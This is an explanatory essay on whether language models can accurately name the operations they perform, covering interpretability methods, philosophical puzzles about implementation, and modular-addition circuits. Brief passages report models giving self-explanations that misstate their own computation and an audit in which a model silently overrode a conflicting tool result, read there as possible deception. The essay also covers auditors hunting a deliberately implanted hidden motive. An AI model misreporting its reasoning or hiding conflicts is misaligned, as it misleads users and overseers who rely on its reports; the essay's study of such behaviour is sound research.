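# Can a language model name the operations it performs? Labelling addition, deduction and recursion from internal activity

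## The question and the background it needs

A large language model is a program that continues text one piece at a time. Its procedures are learned in training, which adjusts billions of numerical weights, rather than written by hand. Whatever method the model has for adding two numbers or drawing a conclusion is somewhere in those weights, undocumented. The model can also write a sentence about its method when asked. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from Anthropic, for 36 + 59. It correctly answered 95 and then described carrying the one, but their tools showed it using a different method.

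There is no strong reason to expect a model's explanation of its arithmetic to match the method it used. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that a model learns to explain arithmetic by simulating the explanations in its training text, but learns to do arithmetic through whatever weight changes reduced its errors. These two kinds of learning can produce separate mechanisms.

A label, like the remark about carrying, is a word or sentence that names an operation. An operation is a step you can write in symbols, such as adding, applying an inference rule, or calling a procedure on its own output. Several methods now produce labels, some by asking the model and some by analysing the numbers it computes internally. Whether a label is right depends on those numbers, so this section explains them first.

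### From tokens to activations

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) report in *PatchLens*, their paper on a tool for showing model internals to non-experts, that one version of the open model Llama splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. An embedding step turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and a stack of layers then revises the vectors. GPT-3 has 96 layers. The vector at a given layer and token position is called an activation.

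Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the layers as sharing a residual stream, a running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. Each layer has an attention part and a part called an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Leaving out a rescaling step, one layer does this to the stream x:

x′ = x + attention(x), and then x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

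After any layer, the residual stream is the original embedding plus the sum of everything the layers have written so far. The stream does no computing of its own. Whatever a layer writes stays there until a later layer cancels it, even if no later layer uses it.

Attention moves information between token positions. It consists of several heads that run in parallel, and the output of one head at position i is

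W_O Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_V xⱼ

Here the weights Aᵢⱼ determine how much the head takes from each position j, and the matrices W_V and W_O determine what it takes and how it writes the result. Position j is either i or an earlier position. The MLP works within a single position. It is a bank of neurons, typically four times as many as the stream has dimensions. Each neuron responds to some combination of the numbers in the stream and adds its own vector to the stream.

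After the last layer, an unembedding step converts the final vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The program picks one token, appends it to the text, and runs the model again. When a sum has a one-token answer, the model therefore does all the arithmetic before that token appears and generates the explanation in later runs. Attention heads in those runs can read the activations at earlier positions, so the architecture permits an accurate account of the sum but doesn't guarantee one.

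### Features

Individual neurons are poor candidates for labelling because one neuron can respond to unrelated kinds of text. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes how one neuron in a small model is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them.

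Researchers therefore look for features instead. A feature is a direction in activation space that they treat as standing for one property, and it is active to the extent that an activation points that way. The standard tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder. The procedure in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) is to collect activations, train a small network on them, and then interpret what the network has learned. The network has to rewrite each activation as a weighted sum of directions from a fixed dictionary:

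activation ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

The d's are the directions, and the f's measure how active each direction is. Training rewards a close match with few non-zero f's. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to a one-layer transformer. According to Anthropic's summary of the paper, the method decomposed 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features.

One feature that Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku is most active on the word "preeclampsia", the name of a dangerous complication of pregnancy. It is also active on a case description that lists a patient's symptoms without using the word. Training gives each dictionary entry a direction and a number but no name, so somebody has to look at the text on which the entry is active and decide what to call it.

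### Circuits, patching and attribution graphs

A circuit is the set of components and connections that carry out one behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, make up a very small one for completing "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace". A neuron in the next layer responds to the mixture and raises the score of "Prize". Nothing else matters. (Real circuits, they add, are much messier.)

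Activation patching is the main way to test a claim about a circuit. Researchers run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save its activations. They then run it on "The Colosseum is in", which normally gives "Rome", but replace the activation at one layer and position with the saved one. If the output changes to "Paris", that activation was enough to carry the difference between the two prompts. If the output doesn't change, either the difference was carried elsewhere or another activation also carried it. Researchers usually repeat this across many layers, positions and pairs of prompts.

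Patching and reading can give different impressions of the same activation. The logit lens reads an intermediate activation by applying the unembedding step early, which shows the vocabulary words closest to it. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, the logit lens ranks "France" first and "Paris" third for the activation at "Tower" in layer 20. Yet copying that activation into the Colosseum prompt makes the model finish "in the city of" with "Paris".

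The difference between the two prompts determines what a patch can reveal. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that swapping the Colosseum for the Louvre shows where the model handles the landmark, swapping English for Italian shows where it keeps the language, and swapping "in the city of" for "in the country of" shows which part selects the attribute. A positive result concerns only the difference the experimenter built in, so the experimenter in effect names what the patch found by choosing the prompts.

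The direction of the patch matters too. Copying a good activation into a spoiled run tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying a spoiled activation into a good run tests whether the original was necessary. In the toy circuit, suppose random words replace "Nobel Peace". Restoring the neuron's output brings "Prize" back. Restoring the head's output alone does not, because "Peace" is still missing, so a researcher who ran only this test would miss the head. Spoiling the good run exposes the head, the neuron and both words. But an important component can still look minor in this second test, because some models contain backup heads that become active when a researcher disables the usual ones. In one study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the backup compensated for about 70% of the lost effect.

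An attribution graph is a more ambitious product, a diagram of the steps from one prompt to one output token. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, build it from a replacement model, in which features trained to reproduce the MLPs' outputs take the place of the MLPs' neurons. The nodes of the graph are the active features, the input tokens, the possible outputs, and error terms for whatever the features failed to reproduce. The edge from node s to node t has the weight

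A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

which is the activity of s times the strength of its connection to t. The edges into a feature add up to its total input. The full graph can have millions of edges, so the program prunes it; the default settings cut the nodes about tenfold and give up about 20% of the behaviour explained. Researchers then group features with related meanings by hand.

Lindsey and colleagues drew a graph of how a model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". In the graph, "Dallas" features lead to "Texas" features, which combine with "capital" features to promote "Austin", alongside a shortcut that skips Texas. They then suppressed the Texas features in the original model and switched on California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the output became "Sacramento". This is good evidence for the Texas step, and much better than the graph alone,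 because the graph describes the replacement model. Error terms make that model's outputs match the original's on that prompt, but its mechanisms may still differ.

The method has other limits. Lindsey and colleagues say that it gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples are the successes. The original version also takes the attention weights as given, so a graph shows what information moved between positions but not why. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) extended the method to cover this in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. Finally, someone named every node in a graph after looking at example text. Lindsey and colleagues chose their names before they ran the interventions, so they at least could not have fitted the names to the results.

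### Where labels come from

Labels for operations currently come from four sources.

The easiest way to find out which operation a model performed is to ask it. Its answer is a self-report, a statement in ordinary output about how it reached an earlier answer. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, warn that such explanations are often plausible but may bear no relation to the computation that produced the decision. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that Claude, when asked to work out the cosine of a large number, sometimes claimed to have done a calculation of which the researchers' tools found no evidence. The tools could have missed it, though, because by the same account they capture only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts.

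Another option is to train a model to report on itself. Li and colleagues ran standard interpretability experiments on Llama-3.1-8B, an open model, and fine-tuned a copy of it to predict the results. The copy had to state which inputs activate a given direction, how a given patch would change the output, and how deleting part of the prompt would change it. Each answer can be checked against an experimental result. They also tested whether a model has privileged access, meaning that it can learn to describe itself better than another model can learn to describe it from the same evidence. They report signs that it does.

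A label can also come from an activation verbalizer, a second model that takes an activation as input and writes text about it. Activation oracles are verbalizers trained to answer questions about activations, typically with answers that researchers already know from the source text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method that doesn't need known answers. In a natural language autoencoder (NLA), a verbalizer describes the activation, another model rebuilds the activation from the description alone, and training rewards a close match. That objective doesn't require the description to be true, or even readable. The researchers keep it readable by first training both models on text summaries and then penalising drift. NLAs still confabulate, writing fluent statements that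 the activation does not support.

Self-reporting and verbalizing are more similar than their names suggest. The copy that Li and colleagues fine-tuned takes the target's internal vectors as input, much as a verbalizer does, and the NLA's verbalizer starts as a copy of the model under study. The larger difference is in training, where Li and colleagues use the outcomes of experiments and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use reconstruction.

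The remaining source is an outside model that never receives the activation. A researcher collects the passages on which a neuron, a feature or a cluster of features is most active and has the outside model summarise what they share. In an example from Li and colleagues, a direction active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris" gets the label "city names". Another language model, called a simulator, can then score the label by using it to predict where the direction will be active in other text. A high score means that the label describes when the direction is active, but the score doesn't measure what the direction does to later layers. "City names" would score equally well whether those layers used the direction to look up a country, used it to compare two places or didn't use it.

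### What people use the labels for

Engineers already use labels like these for debugging. Early training versions of Claude Opus 4.6, a later Anthropic model, sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read NLA descriptions of the activations, which referred to Russian well before any appeared in the output and suggested that the model had guessed the user's first language was "really" Russian. This led the team to search for and find training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the reply was still in the original language.

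Choosing the right label matters more in an audit. In the audit of Opus 4.6 before its release, testers gave the model a simple arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and a code tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and never mentioned the conflict. "Deceiving the user" and "repeating an answer worked out before the tool ran" both fit that transcript, but they call for very different responses. The NLA descriptions contained support for both readings. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues favoured the precomputed answer, partly because the references to deception appeared only at the token where the model misreported the result. An attribution graph then showed that features for "ends with 91" were active while the model was still processing the question, and that they outweighed the "ends in 92" feature on the tool's output. This supports the claim that the model computed 491 before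 the tool ran, but it is much weaker evidence that "deception" was the wrong label.

Auditors also use labels to look for motives that a model does not disclose. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test on a model trained to have a hidden motive. Auditors who used NLAs, without access to the training data that implanted the motive, found it in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% for auditors who used other interpretability tools.

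The question also matters to anyone deciding whether to believe a model's answer. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the case of a pregnant patient with high blood pressure and abdominal pain and had it choose one more symptom to ask about. It chose visual disturbances and gave preeclampsia as the reason. The researchers' test supported that reason. When they suppressed the preeclampsia features, the model's top suggestion changed to decreased appetite, a sign of the gallbladder and bile-duct disorders that had been its other candidate. But a doctor who saw only the reply could not have told this rationale from an inaccurate one, like the account of carrying the one. In some of the studies that Lincroft and colleagues review, explanations brought users' trust in language models closer to what the models deserved, and in others they inflated it. The review also covers methods that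 highlight parts of an input, drawn mostly from work outside language models. Users regularly took the highlighted parts for causes when the model did not rely on them. They probably make that mistake more easily when the explanation is a sentence in plain English.

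## What it means for a network to perform an operation

Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 without carrying the one. Whether a label for what it did is right therefore depends on how specific the label is. "Addition" means only that the model turned the two numbers into their sum. "Carrying the one" also specifies the procedure, so that label can be wrong even when the model's answer is right.

The neuroscientist David Marr made a similar distinction in *Vision* (1982). He asked what a system computes and why, what representation and algorithm it uses, and how its hardware carries them out. One of his examples is a cash register, which computes sums. It usually adds decimal digits from right to left, carrying whenever a column passes 9, and its hardware can be mechanical or electronic.

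People who label a network's operations make three kinds of claim, which roughly match Marr's levels. They may name a function, which is a pairing of inputs with outputs, or a procedure, which is a series of steps from input to output. They may also say that a step happens at a certain layer and token, for example that layer 20 computes the ones digit at the equals sign. This third kind is the loosest match, because Marr's third level is about physical hardware, while a layer and a token are places in a computation that can run on different chips.

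Knowing which function a machine computes can tell you very little about the procedure it uses. Chalmers (1996) compares two machines in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* One outputs zero for every input. The other exhaustively calculates whether the input is prime, then outputs zero either way. You couldn't tell the two machines apart by testing their outputs.

### Plus and quus

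Outputs don't fully settle the function either. The philosopher Saul Kripke showed this in 1982 with an invented operation:

x quus y = x + y if x and y are both below 57, and 5 otherwise

Suppose you have only added numbers below 57, and someone asks you for 68 + 57. You say 125. A sceptic objects that by "+" you have always meant quus, a function that matches addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5, so you should have said 5. You can't refute the sceptic by pointing to your past answers because, as PhilPapers' *Kripkenstein on Meaning* notes, all your past uses of "+" are compatible with quus.

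Likewise, test results alone can't establish that a network computes plus. A perfect score on all 3,249 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 56 would fit quus as well as plus. Testing numbers up to 999 would rule out this version of quus, but not the version with 1,000 in place of 57. For any finite set of tests, some other function agrees with plus on all of them and differs somewhere else.

Part of the puzzle goes away for a network, because you can run it on 68 + 57. Many replies to Kripke similarly say that what you mean depends on what you would answer if asked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* lists this view, reductive dispositionalism, as one of the two most widely discussed direct answers. But people are also disposed to make mistakes, and someone who tends to drop a carry in long sums still means plus. Likewise, a network that outputs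 5 could be adding with a fault for numbers above 56 or computing quus without any fault, and you can't tell which from the output alone.

Researchers normally choose plus because it is simpler and because they expect a network trained on sums to learn something that extends to new ones. That expectation is reasonable, but it concerns inputs that nobody has tried. Stating a range makes the claim narrower and checkable. For example, "adds whole numbers from 0 to 999" covers a million pairs, and a researcher could test them all.

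### The rock and the word processor

Looking inside a system should help identify its procedure, because procedures have intermediate results. A simple proposal is that a system runs a program if you can pair the system's successive states with the program's. In 1988 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that this condition is far too easy to meet.

Putnam compares a rock between 12:00 and 12:07 with a machine that only alternates between two states, A and B. He assumes that the rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, since radiation and gravity from outside keep changing it slightly. We can divide the seven minutes into seven stages, then label every state the rock is in during stages 1, 3, 5 and 7 "A" and every state during stages 2, 4 and 6 "B". The rock has then gone through ABABABA, just as the machine would. The same kind of labelling works for any machine of this kind,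 so on the simple proposal the rock runs all of them. According to the philosopher Shagrir, John Searle made a similar claim that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar.

If this argument is sound, it casts doubt on every label for a procedure. A researcher who is free to pair activations with symbolic states in any way could conclude that a network carries digits when it doesn't.

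Chalmers replies that the pairing must hold for what would have happened as well as what did. Whenever the rock is in a state called "A", however it got there, it must go on to a state called "B". Putnam's pairing doesn't guarantee that, because if conditions had been slightly different at 12:03, the rock might have gone into a state with no name. A program also has rules for states that never come up on a particular run, and nothing in the rock corresponds to those.

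This reply is right, but Chalmers shows that it isn't enough. A system with a clock (a part that steps reliably through a series of distinct states) and a dial (a part that stays wherever you set it) satisfies all the "what if" conditions for every machine that takes no input. For machines that take input, a dial and a record of all the inputs so far are enough, if the system produces the right outputs. So the machine that always outputs zero counts as running the prime test once you attach a dial and an input record. The record doesn't affect the output, but an observer could use it to work out what state the prime tester would have been in.

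In his preferred solution, Chalmers describes a program's state as a list of components. To run the program, a system must have a separate physical part for each component, and each part must be able to vary independently, with the effects the program specifies. Very few systems meet this condition for a complex program.

Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals Cannot Count*, answered with a weaker version of Putnam's claim, that over a finite period every open system implements the trace of a program running on one particular input. He was arguing against the idea that computation explains conscious experience. The practical lesson for labels is that a researcher who watches a network process a single prompt sees only a trace, which a great many programs share.

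### Causal abstraction

Chalmers's test is much easier to apply to neural networks than to rocks, because researchers can change any part of a network and run it again. Causal abstraction is the formal version of the test. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) gives the general theory and restates patching, sparse autoencoders and several other methods in terms of that theory. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses the theory to define when a system implements a computation.

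Both the network and the symbolic procedure count as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables with a rule for each variable that computes its value from other variables. In the network, L, the variables are the numbers in its activations. In the symbolic model, H, they are quantities such as "the sum so far". An intervention i replaces the rule for one or more variables, usually by fixing a value, and Run(Lᵢ) is the full set of values that L takes after that change. Two translations connect the models: τ turns network states into symbolic states, and ω turns network interventions into symbolic ones. H is an abstraction of L when

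τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every intervention i that ω covers. In words, you get the same result whether you change the network and then translate, or translate the change and make it in the symbolic model. In the most direct form of the relation, each symbolic variable has its own group of network variables and no two groups overlap, much as Chalmers required separate parts.

Suppose a researcher thinks a network computes a + b + c by first computing S = a + b and then adding c. The researcher chooses two inputs, a base and a source, and works out what the symbolic model would output if it took the value of S from the source and the value of c from the base.

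| | a | b | c | S | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Source | 4 | 5 | 6 | 9 | 15 |
| Base, with S from the source | 1 | 2 | 3 | 9 | 12 |

The researcher then does the same to the network by patching the part of the activation that supposedly holds S from the source run into the base run. A patch paired with a predicted output is called an interchange intervention, and the prediction here is 12. An output of 6 would suggest that the copied part makes no difference, and an output of 15 would suggest that it also carries c.

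But a correct 12 would be weaker evidence than it looks. If the network actually computes b + c first, copying that sum from the source also gives 12 (1 + 11). A source of (4, 5, 10) separates the two procedures, because copying a + b still gives 12 while copying b + c gives 16. The useful pairs are those for which rival procedures give different outputs.

Patching can't rule out some rival explanations, whichever base and source the researcher chooses. Suppose the copied part holds 4 and 5 separately, and a later layer adds them. The output will be correct for every base and source, even though the network hasn't yet added the numbers at the place where the researcher patched. The formal definition allows this case because τ can map a stored pair of numbers to their sum. To show that the network has already added, the researcher needs a further test, such as comparing the sources (4, 5,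 6) and (2, 7, 6). A part that holds only the sum of the first two numbers will be identical in both.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) turns the test into a score. It is the share of base and source pairs on which the network, after the swap, gives the same output as the symbolic model:

IIA = matching pairs ÷ pairs tested

If 930 of 1,000 pairs match, the IIA is 93%. Researchers who study large models rarely expect 100%. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes their goal as approximate causal abstraction, which relaxes the criteria for a match.

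If we accept an approximate match, the quus problem returns. Geiger and colleagues consider a network that follows a simple procedure except on one input, where it goes wrong. A slightly altered procedure that includes the fault would describe the network perfectly. To say the network made an error, you have to prefer the simpler description even though it fits less well. They suggest the simpler one may predict new behaviour better, which is a good reason to prefer it if the prediction is then tested.

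### When the translation does the computing

The non-overlapping groups are easiest to see in a network built by hand. Geiger and colleagues give one that takes two pairs of objects and decides whether they show the same relation, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. For the first pair, one neuron is active when the first object's number is larger than the second's, and another is active when it is smaller. The two neurons have equal values only when the objects match, so together they represent whether the first pair is the same.

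Groups of neurons in trained networks rarely match symbolic variables this neatly. In an earlier study of a network that learned this task from examples, researchers could not find any groups that did. They found a match only after rotating the activation space, so that each variable corresponded to a set of directions rather than a set of neurons. The definition of implementation therefore allows a reversible recoding of the activations before they are divided into groups, but it doesn't specify which recodings to allow.

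That choice can change what a network counts as doing. Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit that checks whether the first pair matches, computes the final answer directly from all four objects, and outputs it. The circuit never checks the second pair separately, but you can infer the result of that check from the two results it does compute. For example, if the first pair matches and the final answer is "yes", the second pair must match too. Under a recoding that includes this inference, the circuit counts as checking both pairs.

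Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this problem is general. If the recoding can be as complicated as you like, then any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves the task, and IIA is 100%. The proof needs some conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Every layer preserves enough information to distinguish any two inputs.
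- Every layer has some activation that would lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to give each variable its own neuron with at least one left over in each layer.
- The network gets the task right.

The theorem covers interventions that use values which real inputs can produce, as interchange interventions do.

The reason is much the same as with Chalmers's input record. If a layer still contains the whole input, a recoding can use it to compute any intermediate value the algorithm would compute. After the swap, the reverse recoding can produce an activation that makes the rest of the network give the required output. The recoding then performs the algorithm, and the network only has to supply the information and output the answer.

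Sutter and colleagues also show that ordinary training can find such recodings. They used Pythia, a family of open language models, and a task in which, for example, Juana and Kristi find a mango, Kristi gives it to someone, and the model should continue with "Juana". Their symbolic algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. They used a reversible neural network for the recoding. IIA reached 100% on untrained models with random weights. They could also align the algorithm, less accurately, with fully trained models of 31 million and 70 million parameters, neither of which had learned the task.

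These results go further than the theorem, which assumes a network that solves the task. They are strong evidence that a high IIA means little by itself, because a researcher who looked only at the score would have concluded that a network with random weights was tracking who gave the mango.

An obvious precaution is to allow only linear recodings, such as rotations, because the theorem doesn't apply to them. In the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues tested, the linear score rose during training roughly along with the model's accuracy on the task. The score sometimes exceeded that accuracy, so even a linear recoding may be learning some of the task itself. Using only linear recodings also means assuming that networks store information linearly. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence against this, including a finding that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle.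 Geiger and colleagues describe that work as showing multidimensional linear features, and they know of no case in which a pretrained large language model stores a causal variable non-linearly. Linear recodings seem a sensible default for now, though they could miss variables that are stored non-linearly.

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but keep their definition. They argue that even a contrived recoding lets you control the network as the algorithm predicts, and that this is a real causal fact about the network. But the contrived recoding lacks explanatory value, because it doesn't help you predict what the network will do on inputs you haven't tried. A child who really compares two relations should be able to do so with arrows after learning with faces. If the recoding doesn't reflect how the network works, you have no reason to expect it to fit new inputs.

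One of Sutter and colleagues' own experiments supports this reply. IIA was low when the names in the test prompts were absent from the recoding's training prompts. The recoding had apparently learned about particular names rather than a variable that the model uses for all names. But the recodings did work on new test examples in their main experiments, so "new" has to mean different in kind, not just absent from the training set. For addition, that might mean finding S on sums below 50 and testing it on larger ones.

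### Many explanations of one network

A different problem remains even without a complicated recoding. The function XOR outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. You can compute it by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. You can also check separately whether only the first is 1 and whether only the second is 1, then output 1 if either check succeeds. These are different procedures for the same function, so one would expect a close look at a network to show which it uses.

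Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tried this on a network small enough to search exhaustively, with two hidden layers of three neurons each. They first ran every possible subnetwork by itself and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. On average, each subnetwork's neurons could be interpreted as logic gates in 535.8 different ways, all consistent with the activations. They then started from two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that could hold their intermediate values. They found 159 placements with perfect IIA, including at least one for each algorithm.

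As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations found by the subnetwork search rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one explanation. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the number, but only up to about four functions.

Méloux and colleagues compare explanations of the same behaviour under the same standard of evidence. They call two explanations incompatible if the algorithms differ, or if the same algorithm is placed in different parts of the network. Many incompatible explanations pass the tests that interpretability researchers use, so passing doesn't show that an explanation is correct.

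The counts probably exaggerate the disagreement. A network can contain two copies of the same mechanism, as with the backup heads in some language models, and then both locations are correct. The subnetwork search also tests only whether a piece of the network is sufficient when run alone, so adding a harmless connection to a working piece produces another "perfect circuit" but not another explanation of how the network works.

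It is more troubling that two different algorithms reached perfect IIA in the same network, but XOR offers few chances to tell algorithms apart. Apart from the small random noise the researchers added, XOR has four possible inputs, so a variable can be tested on only 16 combinations of base and source. Three-number addition with inputs from 0 to 9 has a million combinations, and many distinguish a + b from b + c. Rival explanations may therefore be much rarer for arithmetic, although nobody can search a large language model exhaustively to check. Méloux and colleagues did try a somewhat larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers. They acknowledge that their networks are toys, but say that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why.

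They also consider whether an explanation needs to be unique. Physicists use both Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, which start from different places but make the same predictions, without having to choose between them. Similarly, an engineer who only wants to predict or control a network can use any explanation that works. But this doesn't establish which procedure the model used, and a label such as "carrying the one" is a claim about that procedure. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't settle the question either, since simplicity never singled out one candidate in their experiments. They suggest stricter standards, such as requiring a causal reason for leaving a component out of the explanation.

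### Making a label testable

"I carried the one" is hard to test because it describes a procedure without specifying where the carrying happened or whether the model would do it on other sums. A researcher could make it testable by adding those details. For example, the claim could be that when the model adds two-digit numbers, a certain direction in the residual stream is active at layer 15, on the last token before the answer, if the ones digits total 10 or more, and that later layers then add 1 to the tens digit.

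How specific the label is determines which test to run. The sum 32 + 51 = 83 involves no carry. Copying the supposed carry from 36 + 59 into that run should change the answer to 93. If the answer stays at 83, the claim about carrying at that place is wrong, but the broader label "addition" is unaffected. The researcher can test that label by checking only the outputs for the 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers.

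The range determines which failures count against a label. If a model stops carrying on six-digit numbers, that refutes "the model adds by carrying" when the label has no limit on number size, but not when it covers only two-digit numbers. Researchers can also use the range to choose which sums to hold back while looking for the carry, so that the final test includes sums they didn't use to tune the recoding.

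The location has to include the layer, the token and the part of the activation, and the label should also state the kind of recoding used to find it. A researcher should choose the kind of recoding before seeing the scores and test it on a copy of the model with random weights. If the label doesn't include a location, someone has to search every layer for one, and with a flexible enough recoding they could find a carry in a model that has never learned to add.

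## How language models add

It is easiest to see how a transformer can add in small networks, because researchers can check nearly every part of them. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, which means giving the remainder when the sum is divided by 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. Each input was two numbers from 0 to 112 and an equals sign, and the training set was 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs.

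The network soon got all of the training pairs right but did badly on the other pairs. Its accuracy on those rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training set, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking. A good label for the network therefore changed from "looks up the answer" to "adds modulo 113", even though it scored 100% on the training pairs both before and after the jump.

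### Adding with angles

An ordinary clock adds modulo 12. To find the time three hours after 10, you turn the hour hand a quarter of the way round and read 1. The trained network does something similar, but it uses several dials at once, each with 113 positions.

The network receives its two numbers as arbitrary symbols, so it first needs a way to represent them. Its embedding step turns each number a into an angle wa, stored as cos(wa) and sin(wa). Here w = 2πk/113, and the whole number k sets how far apart consecutive numbers are on the dial. The attention and MLP layers then combine the two angles, using the standard identities from trigonometry:

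cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

Finally, the output weights give every possible answer c a score:

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc)

The score peaks at 1 when c equals a + b modulo 113. The network adds the scores from all the dials and outputs the c with the highest total.

The network needs several dials because one alone barely separates the right answer from some wrong ones. On the dial with k = 14, an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998, because eight steps of 14 come to 112, one position short of a full turn. The same wrong answer scores −0.99 on the dial with k = 35. The network uses both of these dials and three others, with k = 41, 42 and 52.

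This description is about as well supported as a label for a procedure gets. Nanda and colleagues checked it against the network's weights and activations. The output weights read ten directions in the MLP's activity, a cosine and a sine for each dial, and the formulas for cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)) explained 93% to 98% of the variation along each one. The scores explained 95% of the variation in the network's final outputs. Replacing those outputs with the formula's reduced the error on test pairs, so whatever the formula missed was not helping. Removing the five frequencies the network used reduced its performance to chance, while removing the other 95% of frequencies improved it slightly.

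### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, showed that a network can arrange numbers in circles without adding by the method above, which they call the Clock. They trained two similar networks to add modulo 59. One was a standard one-layer transformer. The other had its attention weights held constant, so its attention couldn't respond to the input. Both networks put the numbers on circles, but only the standard one used the Clock.

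The Clock has to multiply a value from a by a value from b, and attention can do this multiplication. The network with constant attention averages the two points instead. The midpoint between them is

cos(w(a−b)/2) × [cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2)]

The part in brackets depends only on the sum, so the midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre of the circle. The network only has to find the line closest to the midpoint. The regions around these lines look like slices of pizza, which gives the method its name. Finding the right slice requires an absolute value rather than a multiplication, and MLP neurons can compute absolute values easily.

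The two methods score an answer c as follows:

Clock: cos(w(a+b−c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c))

Both scores are highest at the right answer, except when the extra factor in the Pizza formula is zero, which happens when the two numbers are exactly opposite each other. On a 12-hour dial, the opposite pairs 1 and 7 and 2 and 8 both have their midpoint at the centre, although their sums are 8 and 10. No two numbers are exactly opposite when the modulus is 59, but nearly opposite pairs still get weak scores. Using several circles compensates for this, since a pair nearly opposite on one circle can be close together on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle, the Pizza network's accuracy was 32.8%. With three it was 91.4%, while the Clock network cut down in the same way still scored 100%.

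The extra factor also lets researchers tell the methods apart by their outputs. In a Pizza network, but not a Clock network, the score for the right answer should depend on the difference between the two numbers. In the network with constant attention, the score varied only 17% as much among pairs with the same difference as among all pairs, compared with 85% in the standard transformer. Zhong and colleagues then isolated single circles in the constant-attention network and fitted both formulas to its outputs. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation and the Clock formula about 75%. A researcher who had tried only the Clock formula might well have taken 75% as confirmation that the network used the Clock method.

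Changing the network's width or the strength of its attention could switch it abruptly from one method to the other. Many networks ran several imperfect versions of the Pizza algorithm in parallel, and some used neither method. A later paper, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), proposes one abstract algorithm for the whole family. This proposal and the earlier result can both be right, because a sufficiently general description can fit both networks even though one multiplies and the other averages.

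A name that correctly describes a network's inputs and outputs can even be wrong for the procedure inside it. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that a transformer trained to multiply modulo a prime does it by adding exponents, as a slide rule does. Modulo 7, for example, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3, with 3² = 2, 3³ = 6 and 3⁵ = 5. To multiply 2 by 6, you add the exponents 2 and 3 and get 3⁵ = 5, which is the remainder when 12 is divided by 7. Earlier work had found no such structure. Researchers had looked for waves that repeat at regular steps of addition, and the network seemed to use every frequency. Analysing it with waves suited to multiplication shows that it uses only a few.

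### Circles and a line in larger models

Similar circles turn up in language models, although these models learn arithmetic from general text and ordinary sums don't wrap round at 113. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three open models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B got 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B got 98.0%. All three models treat each of these numbers, and each answer, as a single token.

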